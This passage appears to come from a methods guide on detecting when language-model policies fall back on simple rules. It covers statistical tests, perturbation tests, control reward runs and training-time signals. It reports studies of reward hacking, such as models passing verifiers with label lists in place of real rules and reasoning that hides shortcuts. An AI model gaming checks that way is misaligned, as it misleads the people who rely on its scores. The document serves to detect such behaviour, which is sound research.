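An oracle that always finds the best extract agrees with the rule 60% of the time, so nearly all of Policy B's 63% agreement is what the task requires and doesn't show that B mostly follows the rule. The first column is the same for both policies. Only the second shows that they differ in kind, with A choosing the lead in 360 of the 400 articles where another extract is better, and B in only 60.

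If the investigator has only overall rates, one correction is to compare them with the agreement A₀ that the oracle or the human references show with the same rule:

excess agreement = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This gives 82.5% for policy A and 7.5% for policy B. Real data can show a similar gap. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) reports overlaps with lead-3 of 58% to 71% for trained systems and 27% for an oracle. The correction can still fail because errors cancel out. A policy that takes the lead in 70% of the 600 articles where the rule is right and 45% of the 400 where it is wrong agrees with the rule 60% of the time overall. Its excess agreement is zero because the 180 articles where it wrongly takes the lead are offset by 180 where it should have taken the lead but didn't.

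Cohen's kappa is a more general correction that uses the same formula, but with A₀ as the agreement expected between two independent systems that give each answer as often as these two do. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the probability that one system copies the other's response, assuming that it otherwise answers independently and that both systems give each answer equally often.

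However, kappa is always zero when one system never varies its choice, so comparing either A or B with "always take the lead" would give zero. Calculating kappa from whether each choice is right or wrong avoids this. If both policies find the best extract whenever they correctly leave the lead, A is right on 610 articles, B on 910 and the rule on 600. Kappa is then 0.85 between A and the rule and 0.11 between B and the rule. Klein and colleagues warn that a difference in accuracy limits kappa's maximum value. No policy with B's accuracy could score above about 0.26 against this rule, so agreement on the 400 articles is the clearer measure.

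### Building a disagreement set

With right-or-wrong scoring, the disagreement set consists of the items the rule gets wrong. With a graded score s, it can consist of the items on which the rule loses at least δ points to the oracle:

D = {x : s(oracle, x) − s(rule, x) ≥ δ}

The investigator fixes δ in advance and selects the items using only the references and the rule's outputs. Selecting items because the policy did badly on them would guarantee a bad result.

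Testing for a position rule requires only the locations of the important sentences. Grenander and colleagues ranked test articles by the average position of the sentences in the best three-sentence extract. They took the 100 articles with the earliest positions, the 100 nearest the median and the 100 with the latest. Lead-3 scored 46.2 on the early set, 4 points below the oracle, but 20.2 on the late set, 22 points below it. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) builds similar sets but includes only articles whose oracle has exactly three sentences, so that differences in summary length don't affect the comparison.

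Items in a disagreement set may differ from the rest in other ways. In a quick check by Grenander and colleagues, the early articles were often about British politics and the late ones about soccer. A policy that struggles with sports reports could then appear to struggle with late content. Comparing articles on the same topic from both sets rules out that explanation. An item can also enter the set simply because its reference is odd. If each item has two references, the investigator can use one to select items and the other to score them.

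The set also has to be large enough. A measured agreement of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 400 items and about 9 with 40.

A rule may instead be a tendency, such as favoring early or long sentences, that produces no clear set of wrong outputs. Comparing sentences matched on those features can then replace the disagreement set. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) tested how well several methods select the sentences that readers had highlighted in 120 web documents. They matched each highlighted sentence with sentences of similar position and length from the same document that readers had not often highlighted. Before matching, taking the first fifth of each document selected highlighted sentences about 10 percentage points more often than other sentences. After matching, that advantage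 fell to 0.3 points, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 kept advantages of 20 and 21 points, so the models' choices reflected much more than position and length.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe also tested the controls on simulated data in which only position and length affected selection. Grouping sentences by position alone produced a false positive in 20% to 36% of these simulations, compared with 4.5% to 7% for matching. However, matching excluded 38% of the highlighted sentences because they had no suitable partner.

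### Testing for a difference in scores

The policy and the baseline run on the same items, so a statistical test should compare them item by item. The usual method for graded scores is the paired bootstrap. It resamples the test items as described for the headroom share, keeping each item's two scores together, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting average differences as the confidence interval.

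Pairing scores by item helps because some items are hard for every system. Suppose the policy's and the baseline's scores each have a standard deviation of 15 points across 400 items, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The standard error of the difference in their mean scores is 1.06 points if the scores are treated as independent samples and 0.47 points if they are paired. When several items belong together, such as paraphrases of one question, the investigator should resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. Otherwise the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

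For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test is simpler. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use it to detect whether compressing a model has damaged it. Let b be the number of items that only the baseline gets right and c the number that only the policy gets right. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't affect it. If the two systems are equally accurate, each of the remaining b + c items is equally likely to favor either one. For small counts, the investigator can calculate the exact probability from the binomial distribution.

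In the code-repair example, the good repairer fixes 16 functions that the rule leaves broken and breaks none. The chance of a split at least that uneven between equally accurate systems is about 0.00003. The careless repairer's 15 repairs and 15 new bugs cancel out, so the statistic is zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports similar cancellation in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right.

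### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

With few test items, even a large difference can fail to reach significance. Suppose a test has 100 items, including 18 that only the policy gets right and 10 that only the rule gets right. The policy is 8 percentage points ahead, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.13. Reporting that the policy "does no better than the rule" would treat a lack of data as evidence of collapse.

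To support a claim of equality, the investigator needs an equivalence test. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true difference is at least +m and the other against the hypothesis that it is at most −m, where m is a margin. At the 5% level, both hypotheses are rejected if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

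In the news example, policy A is right on 61% of articles and the lead on 60%. A alone is right on 40 articles, and the lead alone on 30. The difference is not significant by McNemar's test (p ≈ 0.23). Its 90% interval runs from −0.4 to +2.4 points, so A also fails an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, and the result is inconclusive at that margin. A would have passed with a margin of 3 points, so the investigator must choose the margin before seeing the results.

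A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' accuracy on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models' accuracy differed significantly between the languages under McNemar's test, but by no more than 4.8 points, so all four still passed the equivalence test.

The choice of margin can decide whether a comparison passes. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021), 56% of comparisons passed under one reasonable margin and 17% under another, before correction for the number of tests. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points out of 100 on the grounds that it is about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between annotators. For collapse, a small fraction of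 the headroom is a sensible margin. In the news example, the lead scores 40 points below the oracle, so a margin of 2 points is 5% of the headroom. Published claims of equivalence rarely set a numerical margin in advance, and Singh found none that did among 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original.

The number of items needed depends on p, the share of items on which exactly one of the two systems is right. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero,

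n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p / m² ≈ 8.56 × p / m²

For policy A and the lead, p is 70/1,000 = 0.07. With a margin of 0.02, the test needs 8.56 × 0.07 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 articles. Singh's published tables use 0.84 instead of 1.282, which would give about 1,080 articles but only about a 60% chance of passing both one-sided tests. The test needs more articles if the true difference is above zero, because less of the margin is left. If policy A is 1 point better than the lead, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points requires about 4,300 articles.

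## Changing the input to see what the model responds to

Agreement rates come from ordinary inputs, where the feature a rule uses often coincides with what the task requires. In a perturbation test, the investigator separates the two by changing the input in a controlled way and checking whether the output changes as the task requires or as the rule predicts. Because the investigator controls the change, the test can show what the output depends on even when the disagreement set is small or empty.

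### Designing the test

The investigator first names the cue, the feature of the input that the rule uses, such as a sentence's position or the word "never". Some tests change the cue but keep the correct answer, so a policy that does the task should give the same output. Others keep the cue but change what the task requires, so an unchanged output is the sign of a rule. Both kinds of test should leave everything else unchanged.

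Before running the policy, the investigator writes down what it should output if it does the task and what it should output if it follows the rule. If the two predictions are the same, the test can't show which one the policy is doing, and the investigator has to change the input in a different way. The baseline is already a program, so running it on the changed inputs gives the rule's exact output. These invented examples cover the five most common changes.

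| Change and rule under test | Before | After | If the policy does the task | If it follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (a negative word means "contradiction") | "The shop opens on Sundays." "It never opens on Sundays." | First sentence deleted | No basis for an answer | Still "contradiction" |
| Shuffling (shared words mean "follows") | "The lawyer paid the tenant on Friday." "The lawyer paid the tenant." | Second sentence becomes "The tenant paid the lawyer." | "Does not follow" | Still "follows" |
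| Substitution (a negative word means "contradiction") | "The shop opens on Sundays." "It never opens on Sundays." | Second sentence becomes "It is closed on Sundays." | Still "contradiction" | No longer "contradiction" |
| Relocation (choose option A) | Capital of Peru? A: Lima. B: Quito. | A: Quito. B: Lima. | B | Still A |
| Renaming (trust a function's name) | `is_even` tests for even numbers. What does it return for 7? | Same code, renamed `is_odd` | Still False | True |

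The same changes also work on longer inputs. Shuffling an article's sentences tests whether the model relies on whichever sentences come first, and removing the question tests whether a question-answering model's answers depend on it.

The investigator should compare outputs as well as scores, because a policy can respond to a cue without losing accuracy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, the training data placed a tag that looked like a web-index reference before every factual question, for which web search was useful, and before none of the mathematics questions. The trained agents searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it. Accuracy hardly differed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. A model trained on the same questions without the tag searched on 1.5% of the tagged problems and 0.1% of the untagged ones, so the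 effect came from training with the tag.

Tags suggesting Python code had no comparable effect when attached to the mathematics questions in training, but the agents had barely improved at those questions. A reassuring result on a task the policy has not yet learned may not hold once the policy learns it.

### What it means when a score survives

If a policy keeps its score after losing information that the task needs, it may be following a rule. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested this on current models using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They report the share of the above-chance score that a model keeps:

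R = 100 × (changed score − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 62% keeps about half of its accuracy above chance. After the researchers deleted every noun, systems that answer without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, an older benchmark written by crowd workers. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote sentences to fool earlier models. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both benchmarks, but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

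Raw accuracy can exaggerate these losses, because changed inputs may push a model toward one answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%, and appeared to keep only 22% of its above-chance accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest-scoring answer. After the correction, the model kept 49% of its above-chance accuracy.

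A model may keep its score on altered input even if it hasn't collapsed. All eight language models scored 93% to 98% on intact, newly written items that lacked the telltale words common in MNLI. They could do the task, even though they could also succeed on MNLI without much of the input. Prior knowledge can also keep scores up when input is missing. On biomedical yes-or-no questions, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the supporting passages, most likely because they already knew many of the answers.

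### Isomorphic perturbation testing

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses renaming to check a model's answers. The models read descriptions of trains and their cars, with some trains labelled eastbound and others westbound, and have to write a logical rule that explains the labels. Correct rules can take many forms, so an ordinary checker runs the proposed rule and compares the resulting labels with the given ones. However, a plain list of the labelled trains also passes this check.

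To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues check the same output again on a copy of the task in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colors and other attributes. Here is their example with two trains.

| | Original task | Renamed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | `train0` has a red car, `train1` has a blue car | `t1` has a red car, `t2` has a blue car |
| Labels | `train0` eastbound, `train1` westbound | `t1` eastbound, `t2` westbound |
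| Output: "A train with a red car is eastbound" | Passes | Passes |
| Output: "`train0` is eastbound, `train1` is westbound" | Passes | Fails, because it doesn't cover `t1` or `t2` |

They call the first check extensional and the second isomorphic, because the copy has the same logical structure as the original. An output that passes the first but fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test also catches answers that present a list as a rule. In one answer, GPT-5 classed a train as eastbound if it had any of several cars, each identified by name.

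The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of complexity. For gpt-5-mini, the number of shortcuts grew with the reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort of gpt-5-mini | Shortcuts, of 1,000 tasks | Valid rules on the hardest 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | 23% |
| High | 84 | 44% |

More effort therefore produced both more valid rules and more lists. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier ten levels and 458 in the harder ten. About three quarters came from one small model, gpt-5-nano. On the hardest 250 tasks, it submitted a shortcut 184 times and found a valid rule for only 3%, which is close to collapse on that part of the benchmark. At high effort, gpt-5-mini fell back on lists for a minority of tasks.

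Models trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. This suggests a link between training with verifiable rewards and shortcuts, but the training methods of the OpenAI models are presumed. Two Olmo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards also produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13.

A paired training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. Under the extensional checker, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. The isomorphic score then levelled off while the extensional score kept climbing, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. Under the isomorphic checker, the gap stayed near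 zero. Training with the weaker, extensional checker was therefore enough to produce shortcuts in this model, and switching to the isomorphic checker removed the reward for them.

These results come from one benchmark about trains, so they don't show how common such shortcuts are in other kinds of reasoning. The test also detects only dependence on names. A policy could output a lookup table that lists the exact combination of cars in every eastbound train, and this would pass on the renamed copy too. Checking the output on trains with new combinations would expose it.

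### Planted shortcuts and the shortcut rate

With ordinary training data, the investigator has to guess which cue a policy might be using. Researchers can avoid the guesswork by planting a cue that agrees with the correct answer throughout training and then breaking the link at test time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, did this with small models of about 10 million parameters, trained from scratch to work through nested calculations step by step. If S(x) is the answer that the planted cue gives for input x, and ŷ is the model's answer, then over n test items

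shortcut rate = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = S(xᵢ)]

This is the agreement rate with a known rule, measured after the researchers have made the rule unreliable.

In one of their tests, the model has to find the last digit of z⁴ + y, where z is the result of an earlier calculation shown in the written steps. In training, the researchers chose y so that the answer always equalled z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ is 81, which ends in 1, so y is 2 and the answer is 3. A model could therefore get full marks by copying z. At test time, the researchers drew new values of y that broke this pattern. If z is still 3 but y is now 7, the correct answer is 8, while copying gives 3. The model's accuracy was 100% on new problems that followed the training pattern. After the change, its accuracy was 7.0% and its shortcut rate was 92.7%, so nearly all its answers were either correct or copied.

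Across six such cues, with 300 test items each, the shortcut rate ranged from 69.7% to 99.3%. For comparison, a random answer matches the cue about 10% of the time when the answer is one of ten digits. One of the six tests had only two possible answers, and the cue was whether the answer appeared at an odd or even position in the written steps. In that test every wrong answer matches the cue, so the shortcut rate of 90.3% is the same as the error rate. It is still evidence of the shortcut, because guessing would have given about 50%.

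Yang and colleagues also trained models of the same design that saw only the current part of the calculation, with the cue hidden. These models scored 86.0% to 99.7% on the changed items, so the items were still solvable. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers made sure the visible part did not give the cue away. For instance, different values of z can give the same last digit of z⁴, so these models could not work backwards to z.

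Shortcut rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots on combinations of instruction and visual cue that never occurred in training. Its shortcut rate is the share of episodes in which the robot attempts the task the cue points to instead of the instructed one, even if it fails to complete that task.

Experiments with planted cues can show that a training method can produce a shortcut, but not that a particular policy has learned one from its own data. Yang and colleagues also used cues that were perfectly reliable in training, which few natural cues are.

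### When the changed input is unnatural

The main objection to perturbation tests is that a score may fall because the changed input is strange or harder, even if the model never followed the heuristic. This applies to most perturbation tests, but not to isomorphic testing, where the model receives only the original task and the new names appear only in the checker's copy.

GPT-4 did well on puzzles about patterns in letter strings, but critics found that it did much worse when they shuffled the alphabet. They took this as evidence that it relied on similarity to its training data. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires exact counting, which language models were poor at. A version of GPT-4 that ran code to find the letters' positions performed about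 as well as people. That version could also reason at length, whereas the other had to answer immediately, so counting may not explain the whole difference.

A comprehension check can catch some of these problems. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) pairs each changed task with a much simpler question about the changed condition. Before judging a model's addition in base 9, for example, the investigator asks it which number follows 18 (the answer is 20). *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) does the same for shuffled alphabets by asking which letter follows a given one. If a policy fails the check, its failure on the main task is weak evidence that it follows the suspected rule.

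### Control changes of the same size

A control change edits about as much of the input but leaves the cue intact. If the score falls only when the cue changes, editing alone cannot explain the drop. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) created two slightly edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The original solution method still worked in one version and failed in the other. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the versions where the method still worked and 78.5% on those where it failed.

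The second edit also made the problems harder by design, so the fall in accuracy has two causes, which the wrong answers help to separate. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle must now present second, so the probability falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed about half of 20 attempts. About 30% of those failures came from treating the problem as the original one, and the rest were ordinary mistakes.

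As a stronger control, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied two kinds of deletion to newly written items, some with MNLI's telltale words and some without. Deleting nouns leaves words such as "not" and "never" in place, while keeping only nouns and verbs removes them. The table shows what share of its above-chance score Olmo 3 32B kept.

| | Items with telltale words | Items without them |
|---|---|---|
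| Nouns deleted | 75% | 57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 50% | 62% |

The same reversal appeared in all seven models tested with both deletions. Both deletions make the text strange, but strangeness alone doesn't explain why the order reversed. The evidence is weaker because most items had a single annotator and the items without telltale words were longer.

### Training on the changed data

Further training can also show whether a model is able to handle the changed inputs. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained older models further on a small number of changed examples, then tested them on both original and changed items. On two sets of sentence pairs with a distracting phrase added, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between one model's scores on original and changed items, without harming its original score. The model could therefore handle the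 changed items, but its original training data had not prepared it for them. Extra training did not close the gap for items with spelling errors, which points to a limitation of the model.

A few examples could fix a failure caused by either a simple rule or unfamiliar text, so quick recovery doesn't show which one was the cause. The model may also learn a new shortcut. On a numerical reasoning set, training on 100 examples closed the gap but lowered the score on the original data, and a baseline of three simple rules scored above 80% on the numerical set.

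A better comparison uses a control model trained with the same strange text, but makes the text uninformative. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to rate image quality, adding a neutral sentence to the prompt either once or eight times. For one model, the sentence appeared eight times with better images and once with worse images in about 90% of cases. For the control, the number of repetitions was unrelated to quality. The table shows how well the models' ratings correlated with human ratings.

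| | Cue as in training | Cue reversed | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with an informative cue | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |
| Control model | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.823 |

Li and colleagues measure reliance on the cue by subtracting the first model's advantage under reversal from its advantage when the cue works as in training:

(0.891 − 0.822) − (0.594 − 0.825) = 0.300

A model that had only become better at judging images would keep its advantage under reversal and score about zero. Both models had seen the repeated sentence throughout training, so its strangeness cannot explain the difference. Without the cue, the first model did as well as the control, so it relied on the cue but had not collapsed into it.

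The starting model needs the same test. When the prompt stated that an image came from a good or bad source, the starting model already partly followed the statement. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.727 when the statements were mostly right and 0.407 when they were mostly wrong. Reinforcement learning greatly strengthened this reliance when the statements were informative and almost eliminated it when they were not.

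### Naturally occurring disagreement items

The rule fails on some unedited items, such as the 20 buggy functions in the code-repair example. Testing on these items avoids the strange text that editing can produce. But like any disagreement set, they may differ from other items in topic or difficulty, whereas an edited item can be compared directly with its original.

Testing on both edited and natural items therefore helps narrow down the cause of a failure. If a policy gives the rule's output on both, strange text and a difference in topic are unlikely explanations. If it fails only on the edited items, the editing is the first thing to suspect. Failure only on the natural items suggests that they are harder or cover less familiar subjects.

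## Control training runs and signals during training

Baselines, agreement rates and perturbation tests can show what a finished policy does, but not whether the intended reward caused that behavior. Suppose a model answers 50% of test questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 70% afterwards. The model may have learned from the reward to solve more problems, or almost any reward might have produced the same gain, for example by getting the model to finish its answers. To find out, the investigator needs a control run, which repeats the training with the same data, number of steps and random seed but a different reward.

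### Choosing the control reward

The right replacement depends on which explanation the investigator wants to test.

| Reward in the control run | What it means if the control gains as much as the original run |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 at random | The score can rise without any information from the reward |
| 1 if the answer has the requested format | Learning the format is enough |
| 1 if the output follows the suspected rule | Learning the rule is enough |
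| The intended reward, but 0 if the output follows the suspected rule | The gain doesn't depend on the rule |

For instance, if the suspected rule is "write longer answers", the rule reward depends only on length. Every other setting has to stay the same, as in Helff and colleagues' paired runs with two checkers.

### Random and format-only rewards in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran several of these controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it for 300 steps with each reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training.

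| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But in the same study, random and format-only rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

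The difference seems to lie in what each model did before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Without this training, making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points.

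Shao and colleagues then rewarded the suspected rule directly, by rewarding any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, over 99% of responses contained code, and the score rose at least as much as it had with the prompt. They also blocked the rule by withholding the reward from responses with that word. The format reward then stopped helping, so its gain had depended on code. Rewarding correct answers still produced a gain, but so did rewarding wrong answers, so code can't be the whole explanation.

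### How a random reward can change a model

Shao and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, so a constant reward is no use as a control. With random rewards, each response's advantage averages zero, so the updates should cancel out.

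The upward and downward pushes on a token's probability don't quite cancel, because GRPO uses clipping to limit how far the probability can move in one round of updates. Once the probability exceeds 1 + ε times its old value, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones, and it does the reverse once the probability falls below 1 − ε times its old value.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, so neither increases nor decreases are favored. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit, 0.68, can take effect, and it favors increases in probability. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does with confidence.

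When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, and some runs improved while others got worse by chance. A random-reward control therefore needs the same clipping and batch settings as the main run, and preferably several seeds.

### Did the model remember the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training data included MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Only correct rewards improved performance steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

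Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main cause of the earlier gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers. But Wu and colleagues also report that the model was typically much less confident on the new 10-step calculations than on MATH-500. By the clipping argument, random rewards should do little when confidence is low, whatever the reason. The experiment therefore doesn't separate memory from other sources of confidence, such as skill at a familiar type of problem.

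*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how random rewards can help even without contamination. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations, and treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### What a gain under random reward proves

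If a random reward produces the same gain as the intended one, the investigator can't attribute that gain to what the intended reward measures. The policy hasn't necessarily collapsed, because training may have strengthened a sound method the model already had.

The intended reward may also have had effects that the benchmark score doesn't show. Shao and colleagues tested the same models on the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems were too recent to be in the training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The training runs also differed on MATH-500, where the share of solutions with code kept rising under random rewards, but under correct rewards rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

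Control runs also help when researchers disagree about a model's starting score. Hochlehnert and colleagues reported a much higher starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without its official chat template, the standard text placed around a prompt, and that much of the apparent gain from training only recovered the points lost by using the template. The 7.7-point difference between the models trained with correct and random rewards doesn't depend on the starting score, so it is a better estimate of what the correct answers contributed, at least under those test settings.

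If the random reward produces no gain, the content of the intended reward mattered. The policy may still have learned a simple rule that the intended reward happens to reinforce, so the investigator also needs a control that rewards the suspected rule.

### The four-arm run of August 2026

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used a random-reward control to decide which of their results to keep. They started with a Qwen3.6 model they had fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The model often left out the requested answer line, sometimes put its answer in the reasoning section, and ignored many instructions to reason in English about a Greek question.

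Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained four copies of a model on the same 2,000 prompts in the same order, with the same seed and eight responses per prompt. Three copies earned rewards for correct answers, the right format and finishing within the length limit. One of these also earned a reward for reasoning in the question's language, and another earned rewards for both that and obeying language instructions. The fourth copy received random rewards. Before training began, they committed to withdrawing any result that the random-reward copy matched.

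| | Answer line missing | Answer in reasoning section | Obeys "reason in English" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% | 73.7% |
| Random reward | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% | 74.0% |
| Correctness, format and length limit | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% | 77.2% |
| Same, plus question's language | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% | 77.2% |
| Same, plus both language rewards | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% | 77.0% |

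The random-reward copy stayed close to the starting model on every measure, so the content of the other rewards probably caused the repairs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made no claim about the accuracy gain of about 3 points. When they had earlier repeated one supervised fine-tuning run with three seeds, accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%.

They describe the repairs as learning rather than drawing out existing behavior, but the control doesn't establish that. Before the Greek fine-tuning, the original Qwen model left out the answer line on at most 3.3% of questions in any subject, so reinforcement learning may have restored earlier behavior. Each copy used only one seed, so the size of the smaller differences is uncertain. The control took about 78 GPU-hours, the same as each of the other runs.

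### What to record at each checkpoint

Control runs let an investigator compare policies at the end of training, while a log kept during training can show when a policy began to rely on a simple rule. At each saved checkpoint, the investigator runs the policy on the same few hundred held-out inputs and records at least five quantities, including entropy, which is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, averaged over all positions in the output.

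| Measure | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | Moves toward the baseline's length | The model has stopped padding its answers |
| Copy rate | Moves toward the baseline's copy rate | The task calls for quotation |
| Entropy | Falls sharply | The model has become more certain of correct answers |
| Agreement with each baseline on the disagreement set | Rises | The set is small and the result varies by chance |
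| Training reward minus a stricter score | Grows | The stricter check rejects some valid answers |

The investigator should calculate the training reward and the stricter score on the same held-out outputs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the reward on training prompts with the stricter score on new prompts would make it hard to distinguish exploitation of the reward from ordinary overfitting.

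The one-problem run of May 2026 in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, described earlier, shows why response length should be logged. Mean length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4% only after the responses had become shorter, so the drop in length was an early warning, which someone saving a checkpoint every 50 steps would have missed.

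Training reward can be high in both good and bad runs. The same study trained separate models on ten hard problems, one problem each. Seven reached an average reward of at least 0.98 on their training problem, but their final MATH-500 accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 71.4%, compared with 64.0% at the start. KL divergence from the starting model is also worth recording. In the study's plotted example, it was much larger for the model trained on a hard problem than for those trained on easier ones.

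None of these signs is enough on its own. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned models, the median length of reasoning fell from 1,010 words to 150 while accuracy on the same 1,000 questions stayed at 72.9%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that random rewards with clipping lower entropy, but that lowering entropy is not enough to improve performance. Accuracy is not enough on its own either. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold.

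It helps to set stopping rules before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos planned to stop a run if entropy collapsed, if responses grew to more than twice their starting length, or if the reward rose while more responses lacked an answer line. They also saved every response with a separate score for each part of the reward, so they could trace a suspicious number to the response that produced it. Before launch, they tried 28 kinds of attack on the reward program and found three exploits in their draft, one of which let fluent text with no calculation earn full marks.

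### How early the model settles on an answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can take a shortcut to the answer and still produce a plausible explanation. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduces TRACE, which measures how much of the reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. The investigator cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer right then, and records the average reward at each point. A model that has found the answer in a leaked problem number needs almost no reasoning, so its average reward is high even at the earliest cutoffs.

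The area under the curve of reward against reasoning length summarizes the result. In an invented example, a policy earns average rewards of 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, for an area of 0.93. Rewards of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at the same points give an area of 0.37, which suggests that the reasoning contributed to the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* reports detection gains of over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in code, compared with language models of 72 and 32 billion parameters that read the reasoning and look for cheating.

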